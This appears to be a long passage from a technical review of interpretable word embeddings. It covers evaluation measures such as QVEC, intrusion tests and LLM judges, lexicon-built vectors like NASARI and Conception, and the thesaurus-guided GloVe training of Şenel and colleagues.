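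Tsvetkov and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the QVEC score. Because it is a sum over dimensions, it grows with their number, so 600 mediocre dimensions can score higher than 300 good ones. Rotating the vectors also changes the score, although the choice of axes is largely arbitrary. Their replacement, QVEC-CCA, finds the weighted mixture of dimensions and the weighted mixture of supersenses that correlate most strongly with each other, and uses that correlation as its score. Rotation doesn't affect this score, which makes QVEC-CCA a fairer test of what information the vectors contain. But it can't be used to compare how readable their axes are, since perfectly labelled axes and a random rotation of them would get the same score.

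The 2016 paper judges both measures by how well they predict usefulness. Across 21 types of word vector, QVEC had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences, and QVEC-CCA had 0.93. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) argues that hand-made vectors are an odd standard because they are subjective and perform worse than learned ones, and that QVEC scores are a poor guide to performance. The correlations are evidence against that last claim for classification by meaning, but for tagging parts of speech both measures had a correlation of only 0.23, even with columns for grammatical categories. The 2019 paper also points out that noisy dimensions barely affect QVEC, so a high total can include many unreadable dimensions.

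### Checking that the vectors still work

A readable vector can still perform worse than a dense one, as the rows of the old count tables did. Papers on readable vectors therefore usually also report some tests of usefulness.

Word similarity tests correlate the cosine between two words' vectors with human ratings of the pair. WordSim-353, from 2002, has 353 pairs, and SimLex-999 has 999. Analogy tests use questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" The program computes king − man + woman and finds the nearest word, which should be "queen". In classification tests, a program might predict whether a film review is favourable from the average of its word vectors.

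Rotating the vectors leaves their cosines and analogies unchanged, so neither test can detect readable axes. They are useful for detecting damage, as a control experiment in Şenel and colleagues' 2018 paper demonstrates. The researchers picked 300 words at random and replaced each dimension of GloVe with the dot product with one of those words. If the 57th word were "raven", the top of dimension 57 would hold words whose vectors point in much the same direction as that of "raven". The results, averaged over ten random choices, were:

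| | GloVe | 300 random words as dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SEMCAT score (λ = 5, n_min = 5) | 29.2 | 47.6 |
| Correlation with similarity ratings, average of 13 sets | 0.552 | 0.115 |
| Analogies about meaning, per cent correct | 78.9 | 2.8 |
| Film reviews, per cent correct | 72.6 | 51.8 |

The readability score rose by more than half without any human categories, but the vectors became nearly useless for analogies and did little better than chance on the reviews.

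Scores on the usefulness tests don't always rise together. In Tsvetkov and colleagues' comparison, scores on WordSim-353 had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy at parsing sentences and −0.38 with accuracy at tagging parts of speech. Researchers can also tune their methods to a test. Faruqui and colleagues chose the settings for their sparse vectors on WordSim-353, so they evaluated the vectors on seven other tasks.

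### Circular scores

The score of 71.3 for vectors built from SEMCAT indicates how high the measure can go. It is not evidence that the vectors are readable in general, because the dimensions were built from the same lists used to score them.

Using one resource for training and another for scoring removes the crudest form of this problem. In 2018 Şenel and colleagues trained vectors on word groups from Roget's Thesaurus and scored them with SEMCAT, which comes from an unrelated source. They still expected higher scores on dimensions whose concept appears in both. Two lists of food words will share many entries even if they were compiled independently. Training that pushes the words from one list to the top of a dimension will therefore raise many of the words from the other, and the method gets credit for a category it was given. A method that discovers its own dimensions does not have this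 advantage. The component for people called David, for example, would score close to zero unless the scoring resource included that category.

QVEC has a similar bias. Some of the vectors in the 2016 comparison were retrofitted, that is, adjusted to fit lexical resources. WordNet is a common choice for this, and QVEC's categories come from WordNet.

Human judges offer a more independent check because they see only the words, without a list to match them to. In the 2018 intrusion test, judges found the intruder on 71 per cent of the thesaurus-trained dimensions, compared with 28 per cent for GloVe, so overlapping lists do not fully explain the improvement in that case.

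### Below the top words

Neither intrusion questions nor the SEMCAT score tests the middle of a dimension's scale, where most words are. An intrusion question uses the dimension's top four words and one from the bottom half. For a category of average size, the SEMCAT score with λ at 5 covers 455 words at each end of a 50,000-word vocabulary. If the top ten words are all animals, a value slightly above average might mean that a word is slightly animal-like, or it might mean nothing.

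Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, studied this question in sparse autoencoders trained on language models. They sorted the text excerpts that activate a feature into ten groups by strength. Judges then saw four excerpts from one group and an intruder that didn't activate the feature. People found the intruder 78 per cent of the time in the strongest group and 64 per cent across all groups. Weaker activations were harder to interpret, though people still found the intruder well above chance.

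A second experiment tested whether the size of a value shows how strongly the feature applies. A language model was given five excerpts that all activated the feature and had to find the one from a different strength group. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the intruder came from the weakest group and the others from the strongest, but only about 13 per cent of the time when the intruder was strong and the others weak. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. If values were a simple scale of intensity, the two cases should have been about equally easy.

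A word's vector can also be hard to understand even when each of its dimensions is readable. Guillot and colleagues point out that intrusion tests cover one dimension at a time, while someone who wants to understand the vector for "raven" has to consider all its active dimensions together. They cite psychological experiments suggesting that people can manage about ten features. When they kept only the ten strongest dimensions of each vector, agreement with human similarity ratings generally fell.

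### Language models as judges

Language models can now do the judging. Musil and Mareček put their intrusion questions to GPT-3.5 and found that it tended to choose words in certain positions. They therefore asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and counted a success if the model found it at least three times. These are the numbers of successes out of 1,024:

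| Judge | word2vec dimensions | Independent components |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 317 | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | 524 |

All the judges put the independent components ahead, but the gap was much wider for GPT-4. The rows are not quite comparable, because a person who guesses passes 20 per cent of the tests, whereas a model that guesses afresh each time would get at least three out of five right in only about 6 per cent. GPT-3.5 also saw four words drawn at random from the top 20, while the people saw the top four.

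Paulo and Belrose gave people and models the same task. On 105 features, scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, compared with about 0.5 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. A strong model can therefore replace a human judge nearly as well as another person can, at least for ranking features. People mostly found the features more readable than the models did, so there was little sign that the models were relying on patterns people can't see. However, Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves, and other people might have found the task harder.

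Results for topic models are less encouraging. *S2WTM* (2025) used GPT-4 both to find intruders and to rate topics from 1 to 3 for how related their words are. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) tested such ratings and found that a GPT model gave the same top rating to topics about students, freedom, women and Russia, although people interpreted those topics in different ways. In *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), language-model ratings and language-model intrusion scores agreed only partly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.68 depending on the document collection. Switching from one method to the other could therefore change which model a researcher prefers.

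### Plausible labels and faithful labels

Suppose a program for classifying film reviews uses a dimension whose top words are all animals. Every judge, human or machine, might accept the label "animals". The program could still be relying on differences between words in the middle of the dimension that have nothing to do with animals, such as how formal the words are. The label would then be plausible, because it fits the words the judges saw, but not faithful to how the program uses the dimension.

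None of the measures above can distinguish the two, since they are calculated from the vectors and not from the behavior of the programs that use them. The same problem affects labels for features inside language models. Researchers usually score such a label by testing how well another model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. Paulo and Belrose object that this is entirely correlational and may miss the feature's effect on the output. In a causal test, researchers would change the feature's value and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. In a 2025 experiment, Paulo and Belrose replaced features' real values with values predicted from written explanations while the language model was running. If the explanations had correctly described what the features do, the model should have worked almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative.

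## Vectors whose dimensions are entries in a hand-built resource

If a dimension has a stated meaning from the start, nobody has to guess that meaning from the dimension's top words. The most direct way to give dimensions stated meanings is to ignore text and have each one record one fact from a hand-built resource. Faruqui and Dyer (2015) did this for 119,257 English words in *Non-distributional Word Vector Representations*.

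### One fact per dimension

Their vectors contain only zeros and ones. A 1 means that a particular resource lists a particular fact about the word. They took their facts from these resources:

| Resource | Words | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 10,794 | 92,117 | "film" has the hypernym "sheet" |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 35,693 | 75,972 | "adoration" is a synonym of "love" |
| FrameNet | 9,462 | 4,221 | "appreciate" belongs to the frame "Regard" |
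| Supersenses | 71,836 | 54 | "lioness" is an animal noun |
| Parts of speech | 35,606 | 20 | "love" can be a verb |
| Connotations | 76,134 | 12 | "delay" has a negative connotation |
| Colours | 14,182 | 12 | "blood" suggests red |
| Emotions | 6,468 | 10 | "cannibal" evokes disgust |
| All together | 119,257 | 172,418 | |

FrameNet groups words by the type of situation they describe. The synonyms come from Roget's Thesaurus and the antonyms from a book published in 1913. Here are six of the 172,418 dimensions for four words:

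| | positive | pink | feeling (noun) | verb | antonym of "fair" | positive connotation (noun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| hate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| beauty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ugly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The similarities are as easy to interpret as the rows. Between vectors of zeros and ones, the cosine is the number of shared features divided by the square root of the product of the two words' feature counts. In these six columns, "love" has five features and "hate" has two. They share two features, since both words are verbs and both name feelings, so their cosine is 2/√(5 × 2), or 0.63. For "love" and "beauty" it is 3/√(5 × 3), or 0.77.

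A word has 34 features on average, so more than 99.9 per cent of the vector entries are zeros. The resources cover the vocabulary unevenly. WordNet supplies over half of the dimensions, but only about one word in eleven has any WordNet features. The connotation list covers far more words but has only 12 features. Two nouns that appear only in that list, both as positive, have identical vectors and a cosine similarity of 1.

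Faruqui and Dyer compared these vectors with text-trained ones on three sets of human similarity ratings and two classification tasks. One task was classifying sentences from film reviews, and the other was grouping the words in three-word noun phrases, as in "(blood pressure) medicine" but "local (phone company)". The first three columns are correlations with the ratings, multiplied by 100, and the last two are percentages of correct answers:

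| | WordSim-353 | RG-65 | SimLex-999 | Film reviews | Noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 65.6 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| GloVe | 60.5 | 76.6 | 36.9 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Lexicon features | 44.6 | 77.8 | 56.6 | 79.4 | 83.3 |
| Lexicon features, compressed to 300 dimensions | 45.4 | 67.0 | 57.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Skip-gram and lexicon features together | 67.1 | 80.5 | 55.5 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

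The lexicon features did far better than vectors trained on text on SimLex-999 and far worse on WordSim-353. Synonym and hypernym links record similarity, which is what SimLex-999 measures. WordSim-353 also gives high ratings to pairs that are merely associated, like "computer" and "keyboard", which few of the lexicons connect. Concatenating the lexicon and skip-gram vectors beat skip-gram alone on every test, so each contains information that the other lacks. But the combined vector again has 300 dimensions that can't be interpreted.

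Two problems remain even for words that the lexicons cover well. Every fact has the same weight, so in the vector for "love", the word's association with pink counts as much as the fact that it names a feeling. Each word also has only one vector, so the vector for "film" combines features of the noun and the verb.

### Letting text set the weights

NASARI, a method from the Sapienza University of Rome, deals with both problems. It makes a separate vector for each BabelNet synset, so the bird and the machine called "crane" no longer share one, and it uses Wikipedia to weight each dimension. Camacho-Collados, Pilehvar and Navigli introduced the method in *NASARI* (2015) and described a fuller version in *Nasari* (2016).

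The program first collects the concept's own Wikipedia article, articles that link to it, and the articles on its hypernyms (more general terms) and hyponyms (more specific terms). The concept's own article counts in full, and a linking article counts in proportion to how similar its text is. English collections draw on 17 articles on average.

The program then looks for words that are unusually common in this collection. Its measure, called lexical specificity, is

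spec(w) = −log₁₀ P(X ≥ f)

- f is the number of times word w occurs in the collection.
- X is the number of times w would occur in a random sample of the same size from Wikipedia. It follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.
- P(X ≥ f) is therefore the probability of finding w at least f times by chance.

Suppose Wikipedia had a million words, 1,000 of them "beak", and the collection for the raven had 1,000 words. We would expect about one "beak" in the collection by chance. The probability of finding three or more is about 0.08, which gives a specificity of 1.1. Five occurrences give a specificity of about 2.4, and ten give about 7. NASARI sets any word below 2 to zero, so it keeps only words that had a probability of 1 per cent or less of occurring that often by chance. This leaves an average of 162 words per concept. The more common tf-idf weighting,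 which multiplies a word's frequency by a measure of its rarity, left 1,561 and did worse in every comparison that Camacho-Collados and colleagues ran.

The dimensions so far are words, which can be ambiguous, so a second version of the vectors uses synsets instead. If the collection contains two or more words with a common hypernym, the program merges them into one dimension named after the hypernym. In the vector for "shore", for example, "ocean", "lake" and "sea" become "body of water". The program then adds up the counts for everything under that hypernym and calculates the specificity of the total. The grouping also helps disambiguate the words, since a word's unintended senses are less likely to share a hypernym with other words in the collection.

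Dimensions with clear names can still have the wrong weights. *A Unified Multilingual Semantic Representation of Concepts* (Camacho-Collados, Pilehvar and Navigli, 2015) lists the strongest dimensions for both kinds of crane, the machine and the bird, in three languages. The English list for the machine starts with "lifting device", and the one for the bird with "shore bird". But the French and German lists for the machine both include wading birds, and the lists for the bird include "tollé" (an outcry) in French and "Fleisch" (meat) in German. The 2016 version added a further condition on the hypernyms to reduce such noise, but its word-based vectors still have "perchlorate", a kind of salt, among the top French words for a river bank. Because the dimensions are named, a reader can spot these errors, whereas similar errors in a dense vector would be invisible.

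To compare two concepts, NASARI looks at the dimensions that are non-zero in both and at where they rank in each vector:

WO = √[ Σ_d 1/(r₁(d) + r₂(d)) ÷ Σᵢ 1/(2i) ]

The first sum runs over the shared dimensions d, and r₁(d) and r₂(d) are their ranks in the two vectors. The second runs from 1 to the number of shared dimensions, and is the highest value that the first could reach. If two vectors share two dimensions, one ranked first in both vectors and the other ranked second in one vector and fourth in the other, the score is √((1/2 + 1/6)/(1/2 + 1/4)), or 0.94. As with the zeros and ones, a person can trace the score back to the shared entries. But dimensions that only one vector has don't lower the score directly, so two concepts that share only their top dimension would score 1.

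### From "theater play" to the Globe Theatre

NASARI builds its vectors from one language at a time, so a concept's description differs between languages. *Conception* (Conia and Navigli, 2020) combines the languages, on the theory that each can correct the others. Its method, also called Conception, turns NASARI's word lists in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish into one vector per concept, in which every dimension is also a concept. The paper's example is the concept THEATER PLAY (capitals mark concepts rather than words).

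The first step retrieves every concept that any of the listed words can express. A candidate c′ for the vector of concept c gets the score

score(c′ | c) = Σ 1/rank(w)

where the sum runs over all the words w, in all five languages, that can express c′. If "play" were third in the English list, it would add 1/3 to THEATRICAL WORK. It would also add 1/3 to MATCH and PERFORM MUSIC, which have nothing to do with the theatre.

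The second step removes such mistakes by comparing languages. For each word, the program counts how many of the five languages support each meaning and keeps the meaning with the most support. The English list for THEATER PLAY includes "tragedy", which can also mean a disaster, and the French list includes "drame". The only meaning the two words share is DRAMA, so DRAMA stays and the unsupported meanings drop to zero. The step depends on the languages being ambiguous in different ways. English "crane", French "grue" and Italian "gru" can all mean either the bird or the machine, so only German and Spanish, which have separate words for them, could show which one is meant.

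The third step adds knowledge from BabelNet's network of relations. Each concept gains the average weight of its neighbours in the network:

new weight of c′ = old weight of c′ + (sum of its neighbours' old weights) / (number of neighbours)

WORK OF ART enters the vector for THEATER PLAY because it is a hypernym of THEATRICAL WORK, and ACT enters because it is part of a DRAMA. If WORK OF ART had ten neighbours and the only one already in the vector was THEATRICAL WORK, with a weight of 0.5, WORK OF ART would enter with a weight of 0.05.

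The last step makes the relations symmetric. Suppose that GLOBE THEATRE has a positive weight in the vector for THEATER PLAY. Conception then raises the weight of THEATER PLAY in the vector for GLOBE THEATRE:

new weight of PLAY in GLOBE = old weight of PLAY in GLOBE + (σ(PLAY)/σ(GLOBE)) × weight of GLOBE in PLAY

Here σ measures a concept's importance, which is the sum of its shares of the weight in every concept's vector. If THEATER PLAY were three times as important as GLOBE THEATRE, and GLOBE THEATRE had a weight of 0.02 in THEATER PLAY's vector, the weight of THEATER PLAY in GLOBE THEATRE's vector would rise by 0.06.

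### Scores at each step

Conia and Navigli tested the vectors on SemEval-2017, a set of human similarity ratings for pairs of words, phrases and names in five languages. The similarity of two words is that of their closest senses, with an adjustment that favours common senses. ConceptNet Numberbatch, their main dense competitor, is a set of text-trained vectors that its makers retrofitted to a network of general knowledge. The figures are correlations with the human ratings, and the last column gives the percentage of word pairs for which a method had vectors:

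| | Five languages | English | German | Farsi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASARI, words as dimensions | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 92 |
| NASARI, synsets as dimensions | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 90 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch 19.08 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 84 |
| Conception after retrieval and disambiguation | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 92 |
| Conception after adding neighbours | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 92 |
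| Conception after making relations symmetric | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 95 |

The final step brought the largest gain, though part of it may be due to coverage. Every method got a neutral similarity of 0.5 for pairs it didn't cover. Coverage rose from 92 to 95 per cent at that step, presumably because some concepts without a vector gained one from the concepts that pointed to them. The same scoring rule probably held Numberbatch back, since it lacked vectors for 16 per cent of the pairs. Conception and Numberbatch tied in English, and Numberbatch was clearly ahead in German. Conception's lead in Farsi is more impressive because Farsi is not one of its five source languages. It could use the same vectors for Farsi because BabelNet lists Farsi words for its concepts.

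Separate vectors for separate senses also helped. The Italian word "borsa" means both a handbag and a stock exchange. None of its closest words in Numberbatch related to finance, and its similarity to "mercato azionario" (stock market) was only 0.42. Conception has one vector for the handbag, with PURSE and CONTAINER near the top, and another for the exchange, with FINANCIAL ASSET and PRICE. It gave "borsa" and "mercato azionario" a similarity of 1.0, the same as the human rating. Conia and Navigli picked this example to illustrate a strength, but mixing senses is a problem for any method with one vector per word.

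They also added Conception's information to dense word-sense vectors derived from BERT, a language model from 2018. Accuracy at choosing the right sense of a word in a sentence rose from 75.4 to 76.4 per cent. Conception therefore contained information that the BERT-derived vectors lacked, although the resulting vectors were also dense.

### What a name leaves out

Even a correctly named dimension can leave a reader unsure what its weight means. The names in Faruqui and Dyer's vectors include the relation, so "has the hypernym sheet" and "is an antonym of fair" are complete statements about a word. Conception's dimensions name only the related concept. WORK OF ART is a more general term for a play, ACT is a part of one and the Globe is a place to see one, but the vector records only a weight for each. Conia and Navigli chose not to distinguish types of relation, for simplicity.

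Named dimensions also don't guarantee that similarity scores will match human judgement. People gave "day" and "night" a similarity of 1.9 out of 10 in SimLex-999, while NASARI gave them 8.0. Camacho-Collados and colleagues found similar errors on many pairs of opposites, and argued that opposites should not all get low ratings.

The length of the vectors is another obstacle. Guillot and colleagues cited evidence that people can manage about ten features at once, but Faruqui and Dyer's vectors have 34 active features on average and NASARI's word-based vectors have 162. Faruqui and Dyer call their vectors fully interpretable, as do Conia and Navigli. The individual dimensions are interpretable by construction, but neither pair tested whether people could use the vectors to understand a word or predict a similarity score.

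### Coverage, fine distinctions and upkeep

Vectors built from a resource have the same gaps as the resource. Camacho-Collados and colleagues added Wikipedia because WordNet lacks many specialist terms, names, slang words and words for recent technologies. The resulting NASARI vectors cover 4.4 million synsets in English, but only nouns. *A Framework for Enriching Lexical Semantic Resources with Distributional Semantics* (2017) found that they covered only 72 per cent of the word senses in its two test sets.

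Improving the resource can improve the vectors. *A Large-Scale Multilingual Disambiguation of Glosses* (2016) added links to BabelNet based on the words in its definitions, without changing NASARI's weighting procedure. The number of synsets with vectors rose from 4.4 million to 4.6 million, and all four scores in the comparison went up, one from 57.4 to 64.7.

A resource can also be too detailed. WordNet 3.0 lists ten senses for the noun "bank". In a sentence about whether two footballers' "behaviour" was unsporting, NASARI had to choose between a person's manner of acting and the sum of an organism's responses to a situation, and it narrowly chose the wrong one. Many English speakers might hesitate too, and this distinction doesn't make a vector that depends on it any clearer. *Word Ladders* (2024) points out that WordNet contains far more words than any one speaker knows, so measures based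 on it don't reflect what speakers know. A reader may have to look up the dimension name "oscine bird", which means a songbird.

Someone has to keep the resource and the vectors up to date. BabelNet 4.0, for example, which Conception used, had 15.8 million synsets in 284 languages, according to *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018). According to BabelNet, version 5.3 covers 600 languages and combines WordNet 3.0 with the October 2023 release of Open English Wordnet. Navigli's announcement of that version listed 23 million synsets, better matching between resources, and corrections to definitions and senses.

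None of this changes the older vectors unless someone rebuilds them. The 2016 NASARI vectors use Wikipedia text from December 2014, so, like the original GloVe vectors, they can't include covid. Retraining GloVe on new text was enough to fix that, but NASARI would also need an up-to-date BabelNet, and Conception would need new NASARI lists in all five languages. As of December 2024, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed no change to Conception's code since December 2020.

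## Training word vectors so that each dimension follows a thesaurus category

The lexicon vectors of Faruqui and Dyer have 172,418 named dimensions but contain no information about words that the lexicons omit. In their 2018 paper, Şenel and colleagues tried to get named dimensions in ordinary dense vectors of 300 numbers, learned from text. They added a requirement to GloVe that words from the same category of Roget's Thesaurus should have high values on a dimension chosen for that category. Plain GloVe fits the text equally well however its axes are rotated, so this requirement might worsen the fit only a little.

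### Cutting the thesaurus into 300 groups

The method needs one group of words per dimension, and Roget's has about 1,000 heads of very uneven size, arranged under sections and classes. Şenel and colleagues first removed phrases and any words too obscure to appear in a vocabulary taken from Wikipedia. A program then worked down the tree from the root:

1. Count the different words anywhere below the current branch.
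2. If there are 452 or fewer, make them a group and go no further down that branch.
3. If there are more, discard the branch and add its sub-branches to the end of the queue. This order is called breadth-first search, because the program finishes one level of the tree before it starts the next.
4. If a branch is too large but has no sub-branches, keep its 452 most frequent words.

A group can therefore be a single head or several small neighbouring heads. Şenel and colleagues found the limit of 452 by trial and error. Higher limits produced a few groups with many words in common, and lower ones produced many tiny groups. At 452 the program produced 566 groups. They dropped the 259 that had fewer than 38 words, then the seven with the rarest words, which left 300.

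The groups contain 16,242 different words, each in about two groups. Some words seem out of place, such as "light" in ARRIVAL, alongside "airport" and "return". It is presumably there because a bird can light on a branch. GloVe has only one vector for "light", so pushing it towards ARRIVAL also changes how the word is represented when it means light from a lamp or the sun.

### The added penalty

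The new objective is the GloVe sum with a second term inside the brackets:

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) [ (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)² + k ( Σ g(wᵢₗ) + Σ g(w̃ⱼₗ) ) ]

- The squared part is GloVe's usual error for one pair of words.
- wᵢₗ is word i's value on dimension l. The first inner sum runs only over the dimensions whose group contains word i. For a word in no group it is empty.
- The second inner sum does the same for the context vector of word j. GloVe's final vector is the average of a word's target and context vectors, so the method pushes both.
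- k sets how much the thesaurus counts against the text. Şenel and colleagues used 0.1.

The penalty g shrinks as the value grows:

g(x) = ½ e^(−2x) if x is below 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise

The strength of the push is the slope of g, which is how fast the penalty falls as the value rises:

| Value on the group's dimension | Penalty g | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.36 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
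| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A word from the WARFARE group with a negative value on the WARFARE dimension gets a strong push upwards. Once its value reaches 1, the push has almost gone and GloVe's error term determines its final value. Replacing the original function with a plain ½ e^(−2x) worked about as well, but with the slower-decaying e^(−x) the training did not converge properly, and with much faster decay the push faded before it had any effect.

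### Why other words move too

The training text was a copy of English Wikipedia with about 1.1 billion words, which gave a vocabulary of 287,847 words. Each word's vector has 300 numbers, so there are about 86 million numbers in total, and the penalty acts directly on only 33,319 of them. Yet "army", "soldiers", "troops" and "insurgency" all have high values on the WARFARE dimension, even though none of them is in the WARFARE group.

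GloVe's ordinary updates raise the WARFARE values of words that often occur near the words in that category. When the model underestimates how often "insurgency" occurs near "battle", it adds a small multiple of the context vector for "battle" to the vector for "insurgency". If that context vector has the value 1.0 on the WARFARE dimension and 0.1 on another, the correction is ten times as large on WARFARE. When the model overestimates, it subtracts a multiple instead, which limits the WARFARE values of words that have less to do with war.

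Şenel and colleagues emphasise that they guided less than 0.05 per cent of the numbers in the word vectors. The figure is correct but understates the guidance, because they measured readability on the 50,000 most frequent words, and the 16,242 words in the groups could make up almost a third of those.

### What the new vectors gained

Five judges answered 300 intrusion questions about GloVe's dimensions and 300 about the new vectors' dimensions, in random order. They averaged 85 correct answers for GloVe and 212 for the new vectors. The lowest individual score on the new vectors was 170, and the highest on GloVe was 97. Allowing for lucky guesses, about 190 of the new vectors' 300 dimensions were interpretable, compared with about 30 of GloVe's.

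The judges didn't see the Roget labels, so their answers show that the top words belong together, but not whether the label describes them. Often the label fits, as with the FOOD dimension, which begins with "meal, dishes, bread, eaten, dessert". But the top words of PATERNITY include "maternal", "grandmother" and "mother", so that dimension is about family, and it would be wrong to read a high value there as a sign of fatherhood.

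The average correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.552 to 0.579, with gains on 12 of the 13 test sets. Accuracy on analogy questions hardly changed, going from 78.9 to 80.0 per cent on questions about meaning and from 64.1 to 63.5 per cent on questions about grammar. The largest gain was on the 110 analogy questions made up entirely of words from the groups, where accuracy rose from 77.3 to 83.6 per cent, only seven more correct answers.

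Other methods for making vectors readable lost much more accuracy on analogies. Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors scored 54.5 per cent across all the analogy questions and SPINE, a sparse autoencoder method, scored 12.6 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for the thesaurus-based vectors. The comparison puts SPINE at a disadvantage, since its designers had tested it on a vocabulary of 15,000 words.

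The reported gain in classifying film reviews, from 72.6 to 78.3 per cent, is doubtful. In the journal version, Şenel and colleagues report 76.1 per cent for plain GloVe with 200 dimensions and 77.6 per cent with 400, so its 72.6 per cent with 300 looks like an outlier. The preprint lists 77.3 per cent for the same 300-dimensional vectors in a different table. If that is the right figure, the gain is about 17 reviews out of 1,743, which could easily be due to chance.

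Raising k above 0.1 made the vectors only a little more interpretable, and raising it above 0.3 brought no further gain. The SEMCAT score depends only on how words rank, so it stops improving once the thesaurus words reach the top. Higher values of k also reduced accuracy on grammatical analogies. SEMCAT scores fell slightly as the number of dimensions grew, from 69.9 for 200 dimensions to 65.2 for 300 and 61.8 for 400. This may be partly because the longer vectors had to use smaller groups.

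### Polish places on the TASTE dimension

Şenel and colleagues looked for dimensions that made less sense and printed four of them, including TASTE. Its top words include "classical", "elegance" and "connoisseur", but the first is "polish", and "kraków", "katarzyna" and "warsaw" appear further down. "Polish" in the sense of refinement belongs with taste, but in lower-case text it has the same vector as the nationality, so the ordinary GloVe updates also raised the values of Polish names on this dimension. Şenel and colleagues suggest that "warsaw" had too few strong links to other words to offset this effect.

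"Culture" probably had a similar effect on the TASTE list, which also includes "przeworsk", "cucuteni" and "plaquemine", the names of archaeological cultures. "Drug" and "overdose" are near the top of the REDUNDANCY list, perhaps because a thesaurus lists the phrase "a drug on the market". Very rare words are also a problem. For example, the top word for MOTION is "nektonic".

All of these errors occur because each word form has only one vector. The mechanism that extends a category to words missing from the thesaurus spreads wrong senses just as readily. Şenel and colleagues say most dimensions they inspected were much better than these four.

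### A baseline without any retraining

There is a much simpler way to get a dimension for each Roget group. Take finished GloVe vectors, average the vectors of the words in the group, and give every word in the vocabulary its dot product with that average. Şenel and colleagues ran this as a control:

| | GloVe | Projection onto group averages | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMCAT score, n_min = 5 | 29.2 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
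| SEMCAT score, n_min = 10 | 19.2 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| Correlation with similarity ratings | 0.552 | 0.252 | 0.579 |
| Analogies about meaning, per cent | 78.9 | 12.4 | 80.0 |
| Analogies about grammar, per cent | 64.1 | 19.7 | 63.5 |
| Film reviews, per cent | 72.6 | 77.3 | 78.3 |

On the automatic score, the projection matches the trained vectors at one setting and clearly beats them at the other. One likely reason is that the projection ranks words by how close they are to the group, so a word that fits poorly, like "light" in ARRIVAL, ranks low, whereas the penalty raises the scores of every word on the list.

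The readability score therefore gives no reason to prefer the new training method. It also measures each dimension separately, so thirty dimensions with nearly the same top words could all score well, although a reader would learn little from the last 29.

That kind of duplication probably ruined the similarities. Suppose two unrelated words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0, and two group averages point along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the words onto these averages gives the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.96. The averages largely overlap, so the projection counts whatever they share twice. With 300 averages, it may count shared parts many times.

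Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, measured this effect in vectors that represent images and their captions. Concepts that tend to occur together, such as "red" and "apple", have group averages that point in more similar directions. Averages were best at detecting a single named concept, scoring 0.907 (where 0.5 is guessing) against 0.868 for directions trained to be separate. But the averages typically overlapped three times as much, at 0.171 against 0.057, and they worked less well in combination. When the task was to find an image by adding up ten of its attributes, the right one was in the top five 57 per cent of the time with averages and 73 per cent with the separated directions.

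The film review results suggest that the projection didn't destroy the information in the vectors. A classifier can partly undo the overlap because it learns its own weights, whereas cosine similarity uses the dimensions without reweighting them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the projection onto 300 random words should be just as reversible, yet it scored only 51.8 per cent.

The penalty therefore adds the combination of readable dimensions and cosines that still measure similarity. But Şenel and colleagues didn't compare it with the rotation of GloVe that brings its axes as close as possible to the 300 group averages. That rotation would keep the similarity score at exactly 0.552, leaving only the readability of its axes to test. The rotation they did include made no use of the thesaurus. The judges didn't see the projection either, so it might also have matched the 212 correct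 answers.

### Using both ends of a dimension

The 2018 method assigns a meaning only to the high end of each dimension. *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) assigns a separate group to each end, so 300 dimensions can represent 600 concepts. The method, called BiImp (bidirectional imparting), is built on word2vec. It uses the same penalty function g, with a weight called k_w, but reverses the term's sign for the second group in each pair to push values down.

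The printed formula isn't symmetrical. It uses −g(x) where one would expect g(−x), so the downward push would get stronger as a value fell instead of fading. This may just be a misprint, though the lower ends scored higher than the upper ends in nearly every setting the paper tabulates.

The program pairs most groups at random and tries again if two groups share a word, since the penalty would push that word in both directions. This check covers only the listed words, so an unlisted word related to both concepts could still end up in the middle of the dimension and appear unrelated to either.

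Şenel and colleagues took groups from Roget's and, separately, from WordNet, where the program kept splitting the largest branch into its more specific terms. The WordNet groups gave somewhat lower readability but did less damage to similarities and analogies, so they used those for the main results. The next table is for a version in which one dimension runs from male to female and the other 299 follow WordNet groups:

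| | word2vec | k_w = 0.1 | k_w = 0.2 | k_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMCAT score, upper ends | 12.8 | 36.9 | 41.2 | 54.3 |
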